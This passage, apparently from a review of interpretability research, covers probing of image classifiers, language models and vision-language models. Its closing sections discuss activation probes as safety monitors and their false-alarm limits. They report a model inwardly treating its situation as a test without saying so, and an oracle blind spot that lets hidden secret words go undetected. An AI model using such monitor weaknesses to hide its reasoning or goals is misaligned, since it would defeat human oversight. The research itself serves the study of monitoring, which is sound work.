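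Earlier results on position and size seemed to show instead that classifiers preserve or even sharpen properties that the labels leave out. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. If a probe's accuracy falls from 90% before training to 50% after, and chance is 14%, training has strongly suppressed the property, but it is still clearly decodable. Reizinger and colleagues compared their readouts of position and size with raw pixels rather than an untrained network, so some of those properties may have been even easier to decode before training.

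What the features keep also depends on the layer. Hermann and Lampinen probed only upper layers, and in Xie and colleagues' experiment, varying position made it harder to decode in the last two layers but not in the middle ones. Position may also survive because it helps a network recognise shapes, whereas a triangle's colour doesn't help if it is random.

Suppression can also mean that a property becomes less prominent without becoming less decodable. *IRIS* (2026) measured how vision transformers encode the orientation of striped patterns. In some layers, orientation no longer determined which patterns had similar representations, yet a linear readout of orientation scored above 95% in every layer tested. Orientation is probably easier to decode from such simple patterns than from photographs.

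Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two properties predicted the label equally well. Colour was more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less decodable property was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

A network can also rely more on an easy clue than on a more reliable one. In one test, the input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could compute the easy clue from the first half, but computing the difficult clue from the second half required comparing digits with one another. The network relied mainly on the easy clue even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the difficult clue only when the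 network used it, and a nonlinear probe did little better than a linear one.

An unused property is less likely to be decodable if it is hard to compute. The individual digits were still about 80% decodable when they were unrelated to the label, but the network did not combine them unless the label required it. Position or colour may remain decodable in a trained classifier partly because they are decodable even in a random network.

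Easy features can also make difficult ones harder for researchers to detect. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy and a difficult feature, and found that its representations closely resembled those of a network trained only on the easy one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) extends this work to other causes of unequal representation, including the order in which a network learns its features. *Representation biases* (2025) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that produce strong signals and miss others that also affect behaviour.

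### Penalising class selectivity

Changing the loss can test whether a network needs units that prefer particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained networks to minimise

cross-entropy − *αμ*,

where *μ* is the average class selectivity of the hidden units. They averaged it within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. A negative *α* penalises selectivity, a positive one rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. The table shows what happened when they penalised it.

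| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 cut to 0.22 | 51.6% rose to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 cut to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

The networks didn't need most of the class selectivity they normally learn, and rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested. At the largest setting for ResNet18, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

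However, a network could satisfy the penalty without changing what the layer encodes. Suppose two units have activations of (2, 0) for cats and (0, 2) for dogs, so each has a selectivity of 1. Adding 10 to every activation gives (12, 10) and (10, 12), and selectivity falls to 2/22, or about 0.09. The difference between the units still separates cats from dogs equally well. Rotating the activations, as Bau and colleagues did, could also hide selectivity by spreading it over many units.

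Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of units in one network that vary together with weighted sums in another. Shifting or rotating a representation does not affect the result. Networks trained with a penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty did more than shift or rotate the same representation.

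Leavitt and Morcos then searched each layer for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. In most layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, but in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed. They conclude that the penalty reduces selectivity in every direction, which is too strong for those two layers. Some selectivity there probably moved from single units to combinations of them, as expected so close to the output.

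Lower selectivity had a drawback that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), the same researchers found that penalising selectivity made networks easier to fool with adversarial changes, tiny pixel alterations calculated to cause mistakes. However, the penalty raised accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, such as blurred ones, by up to 4 points.

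Selective units may also matter more during training than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity rises sharply in the early and middle layers during the first few passes through the data, and that removing selective units during this period does more damage than removing them later. Preventing this rise lowered training accuracy. That need not contradict the improvement on Tiny ImageNet, because Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on new pictures, which can rise even when a network fits its training pictures less well.

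The penalty applies only to class selectivity, so it might not affect concept units such as the earlier snow unit, or might even encourage them.

### Shape or texture

The labels can also stay the same while the pictures change. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested whether ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely on shape or texture. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers and 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

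They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Each picture kept its label and its overall shape, but its texture no longer indicated its class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture and the labels were the same as before, so the earlier preference for texture came from the training pictures.

The new features also transferred better. The network trained on repainted pictures had the correct class among its top five answers for 82.6% of ordinary pictures, while the ordinary network did so for 16.4% of repainted ones. A control network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70% on ordinary ImageNet but 10% on the repainted version, which confirms that repainting removes most of the local information that is enough to classify ordinary photographs.

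These tests measure which information determines a network's output, not which information its features contain. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier research in which shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet classifier. The ordinary networks' features may therefore have contained shape information even when texture determined their output.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They point out that the repainted textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that they covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more area than the shape. People had answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

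Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, or removed the colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
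| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. But by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Because the damage was unequal and shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, the figures are better for comparing networks than for ranking shape against texture.

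The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still recognise a smoothed picture from its shape. Both papers found that the overall arrangement of an object mattered little to an ordinary ResNet-50, which kept 83% of its accuracy when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled. They disagree partly about whether to call the small patterns that remain after shuffling texture or local shape.

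Both also found that training can change what a network relies on even when its architecture stays the same. Training ResNet-50 with the modern recipe, which takes longer and alters the pictures in more varied ways, more than doubled the accuracy it kept on the finer grid. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of pictures, the networks for medical images generally depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture. Fields and residential areas have few distinctive outlines, so texture may be the best evidence available.

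Networks trained on the same data with the same loss can still learn different features. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), Mehta and Bonner trained vision transformers on artificial pictures and examined whether decoding individual patches gave a faithful explanation of the output. The loss and the data both affected the result, but changing only the random seed could change it too. They trained only one network for each setting of their larger architectures, so small differences between those settings could be due to chance.

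## Reading hidden layers in language models and working systems

A language model that predicts the next word trains with the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. Instead of classes, it has a vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the final layer gives every token a score, and the token that actually comes next is the label. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore contains 999 labelled examples, and nobody has to write the labels. As in a classifier, the loss sets no targets for the hidden layers.

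Concepts that nobody labelled also appeared in language models. Barez and colleagues mention early work that found recurrent network units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

Some of the theory applies better to language models than to photograph classifiers. "She poured a cup of" can continue with "tea" or "coffee", so the model has to output accurate probabilities instead of one certain answer. In Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, this uncertainty lets features recover latent factors. Full neural collapse, however, is usually impossible, because evenly spaced points for *C* classes need *C* − 1 dimensions. The language model Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens, which serve as its classes, but only 4,096 activations per position.

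The comparison with classifiers fails in several ways. "Furry" is a concept but not a class for an ImageNet classifier, whereas a language model has an output score for the word "furry" and for most other concepts people can name. A language model's layers also produce a vector for every position, and later positions draw on earlier ones. Information that doesn't help predict the next token may be needed twenty tokens later, so it is hard to call anything in a layer irrelevant. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that information bottleneck theory defines a good representation relative to a known target, but a general-purpose model has to handle questions that nobody has asked yet. Finally, the model's output becomes part of its input, so a probe on a later position may simply detect a word that the model has already written.

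### Relations between words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested whether a model's activations encode how two words are related. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from the dictionary database WordNet, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into short neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". They averaged the activations over all tokens in each sentence and trained a linear probe to classify the pair as one of the four relations or as unrelated. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer. Guessing would give 20%.

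| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | happy, sad | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More specific | dog, beagle | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| More general | dog, animal | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Same meaning | happy, joyful | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated | dog, table | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Accuracy rose with model size, and the four relations kept the same order of difficulty. The best layers varied too much to identify one place where a model encodes relations.

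A further test swapped the two words, which turns a "more specific" pair into a "more general" one and vice versa. In Llama, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% on pairs that were originally "more specific", but only from 88% to 81% on those that were originally "more general". Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent the direction of the relation unevenly. The probe may also have relied partly on the kinds of words in each set. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer before and after the swap, so a correct answer would become wrong.

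They then used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into 32,768 features per layer and trained probes on those features. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features with the largest probe weights. With the probe limited to the four relations, adding these features to unrelated pairs increased the share it assigned to the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from related pairs turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 24% of synonyms and 62% of opposites. The same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

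These interventions are a much weaker test than ablation, though they look similar. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum, so changing the features with the largest weights will almost certainly change it. The results show that a small part of the dictionary carries most of the probe's evidence, at least in Llama (the effects in GPT-2 were small). They don't show that Llama uses those features to predict the next word, and Diera and Scherp don't claim this.

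### Following a pedestrian through a model

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into the format of word vectors, and a language model processes them together with the question. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of six such models, each small enough to be considered for use in a car.

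The pictures came from a driving simulator. Within each set, they differed in only one respect: whether a pedestrian was there, how many pedestrians there were, which of a truck's indicators was lit, or which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. The objects were between 5 and 50 metres away. The probes were trained on pictures from some simulated towns and tested on pictures from another, so they could not succeed by memorising the scenery. Accuracy is corrected for chance using (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the measured accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, a probe that chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time scores 90%.

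The presence of a pedestrian could be decoded almost perfectly from the later layers of the vision encoder at distances up to 20 metres, and less accurately beyond that. Counts became easier to decode inside the language model. In Ovis2.5, the score for pedestrian counts at 10 metres rose from 68% to 88% between layers 12 and 16.

The probe's score on the truck's indicators depended heavily on the readout. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the vision encoder's activations over the whole picture, the probe could hardly tell left from right. When they averaged the two sides separately, the score for Ovis2.5 at 5 metres was about 85%. The overall average had destroyed the information, which was in the arrangement of the patches. In the middle of the language model, the score from the ordinary average plus the last token jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers, apparently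 because the model had converted a difference in position within the picture into a direction in its activations.

This second step failed for orientation. The vision encoders of some models contained enough information to tell which way a nearby bicycle was facing, but the probes decoded the direction poorly from the language model.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Theodoridis and colleagues also compared the models' answers with probes on the last token's activations in the final layer. The model computes its answer from this vector in one linear step. They call a model's poor performance a *perceptual failure* if the probe also does badly, because the information did not reach this vector in linear form, and a *cognitive failure* if the probe does well. For the indicators at 5 metres, the probe on InternVL3.5 was nearly perfect, while the model's answers were close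 to chance.

To see how this can happen, suppose the score for "left" minus the score for "right" is 3 when the left indicator is lit and 1 when the right one is. Both differences are positive, so the model always answers "left" and is right half the time, but a threshold at 2 separates the two cases perfectly. The probe learned where to put its threshold from hundreds of labelled pictures of trucks, and the model's output layer had no such training. A cognitive failure therefore shows that the activations differed between the two cases, but the model may not have linked that difference to the words "left" and "right". It doesn't follow that the model had computed the answer and failed to output it.

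Two further tests suggest that some of the probes had detected more than artifacts of the simulator. On 168 real street photographs, the probes for pedestrians were right 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Theodoridis and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the activations while the models described a picture. In their examples, a pedestrian disappeared from the description, one traffic barrel became two traffic cones, and a left indicator became a right one, but orientation was an exception.

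They report that the rest of each description stayed accurate, but in the example where the pedestrian vanished, a stop sign also became a yield sign. The direction for "pedestrian" may also affect other things, or the model may just have worded a new description differently.

### What survives into the scores

A model's one-word answer contains very little of what its hidden layers encode, but the scores used to choose that word can contain much more. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three vision-language models pictures of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders and asked them to answer questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" in one word. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the object the question asked about, using either a hidden layer or only the highest scores for the first word of the answer. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were as follows.

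| What the probe receives | Colour | Shape | Size | Position in a 3 by 3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 11% |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 37% |
| Top 2 scores ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 37% | 56% | 11% |
| Top 30 to 40 scores | 84% | 87% | 73% | 18% |
| Top 500 to 600 scores | 85% | 100% | 87% | 35% |

Nearly all the decodable information about the object's colour is in the scores of a few dozen tokens that the model would hardly ever output here, while the two scores that decide the answer contain almost no information about the object. Dosovitskiy and Brox found the same pattern in AlexNet, where most of the information about an apple's colour was in the scores of classes outside the top five.

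Some of this information came from the question, because a probe can learn "blue" from the words "blue cylinder" without the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated properties mentioned in the question from those that were not. Probes could decode both, though they did better on those in the question. Properties of other objects in the picture were harder to recover, but the number of objects became easier to predict as the probe received more scores.

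Many commercial services show the top 20 scores for each token. Using only those scores, the probes still identified colour correctly up to 48% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B and up to 56% for LLaVA-7B, another of the three models. A user might therefore learn things about a picture that the visible answer does not contain. But although the scores vary with an object's size, size did not necessarily influence the "yes".

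### Translating activations into words

A language model scores almost every word, so researchers can use its vocabulary to read its hidden layers. The *logit lens* applies the model's final linear step to a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last one. Later versions first apply a learned correction or, in the Jacobian lens, an average of derivatives measuring how changes in a middle layer affect later computation.

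Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text add enough noise to spoil this average. Their revised lens groups similar activations, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts, and then filters out spurious words. In tests they describe as preliminary, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The filtering makes the lists easier to read, but a clean list is therefore partly a product of the filter.

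Other tools describe activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into text, and the second rebuilds the vector from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to contain information about the activations.

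Training does not explicitly reward the text for being true or even understandable. The second copy could learn to interpret a phrase differently from a human reader and still rebuild the vector accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions with other methods. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation only implied it. Their employer, Anthropic, used the tool to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this.

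### Readouts as monitors

A probe can also monitor a system while it is in use. Developers collect examples with and without the behaviour they want to catch, train a linear probe to tell them apart, and set an alarm to go off when the probe's output exceeds a threshold. Running the probe takes one weighted sum per token, a tiny amount of computation compared with the model's own.

A probe's alarms are hard to trust when the behaviour is rare, just as the aeroplane unit was unreliable because aeroplanes are rare in ImageNet. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour, a probe that catches 99% of such conversations and flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Its alarms can be used to select conversations for closer inspection, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Training a probe also requires examples of the behaviour, whereas a tool that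 describes activations in words might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

Demand for such monitors has grown because models now do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, rather than on a complete account of how networks compute. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

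### A reader with a blind spot

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt, and it replies in ordinary language. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the particular model it will interpret can make it worse at detecting what it most needs to detect, although this seems a natural way to train one.

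They trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, in which each copy gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. There were five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy, plus one on the original model, and asked "What is the secret word in this text?" For copies trained only on the hinting game, the results were:

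| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

For copies trained to refuse all requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

The blind spot was specific to the word, not the model under study. When one copy had two secret words, leaf and moon, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in all the activations an oracle trained on, whatever the right answer was. Since naming the word would usually have been wrong, the oracle may have learned to ignore the trace.

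The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the secret word about 93% of the time when the activations came from hints, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Bersia and Gaintseva applied the "leaf" oracle's output step to the same layer, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among all tokens. For the oracle trained on the original model, its rank was 3. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 alone restored more of the word's probability than undoing it anywhere else. The failure therefore seems to lie in how the oracle turns its activations into an answer.

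Bersia and Gaintseva also probed the guessing-game models directly. These plain probes were more than 98% accurate even when the model was answering questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", but Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the probes may not have detected the word at all. There were only four trained copies, or *checkpoints*, for each word, and examples from the same checkpoints appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe could have learned to recognise each checkpoint by some trace of its training and then looked up the corresponding word, much as a probe on a collapsed layer can look up the class.

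In some conditions where the probe was nearly perfect, a version of the logit lens ranked the secret word hardly better than chance, as we would expect if the probe was relying on something other than the word. Probes trained on one kind of checkpoint also worked on others with the same secret word, so they had not merely memorised individual checkpoints. But checkpoints with the same word shared much of their training text, and could share traces of that text besides the word.

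The caution was about probes on the guessing-game models, but the probe inside the oracle has a similar weakness because its training and test examples also came from the same checkpoints. This probe also used activations recorded while the oracle was writing its reply, so if the oracle tended to answer "tree" when the secret word was "leaf", the probe could have identified "leaf" from the wrong answer.
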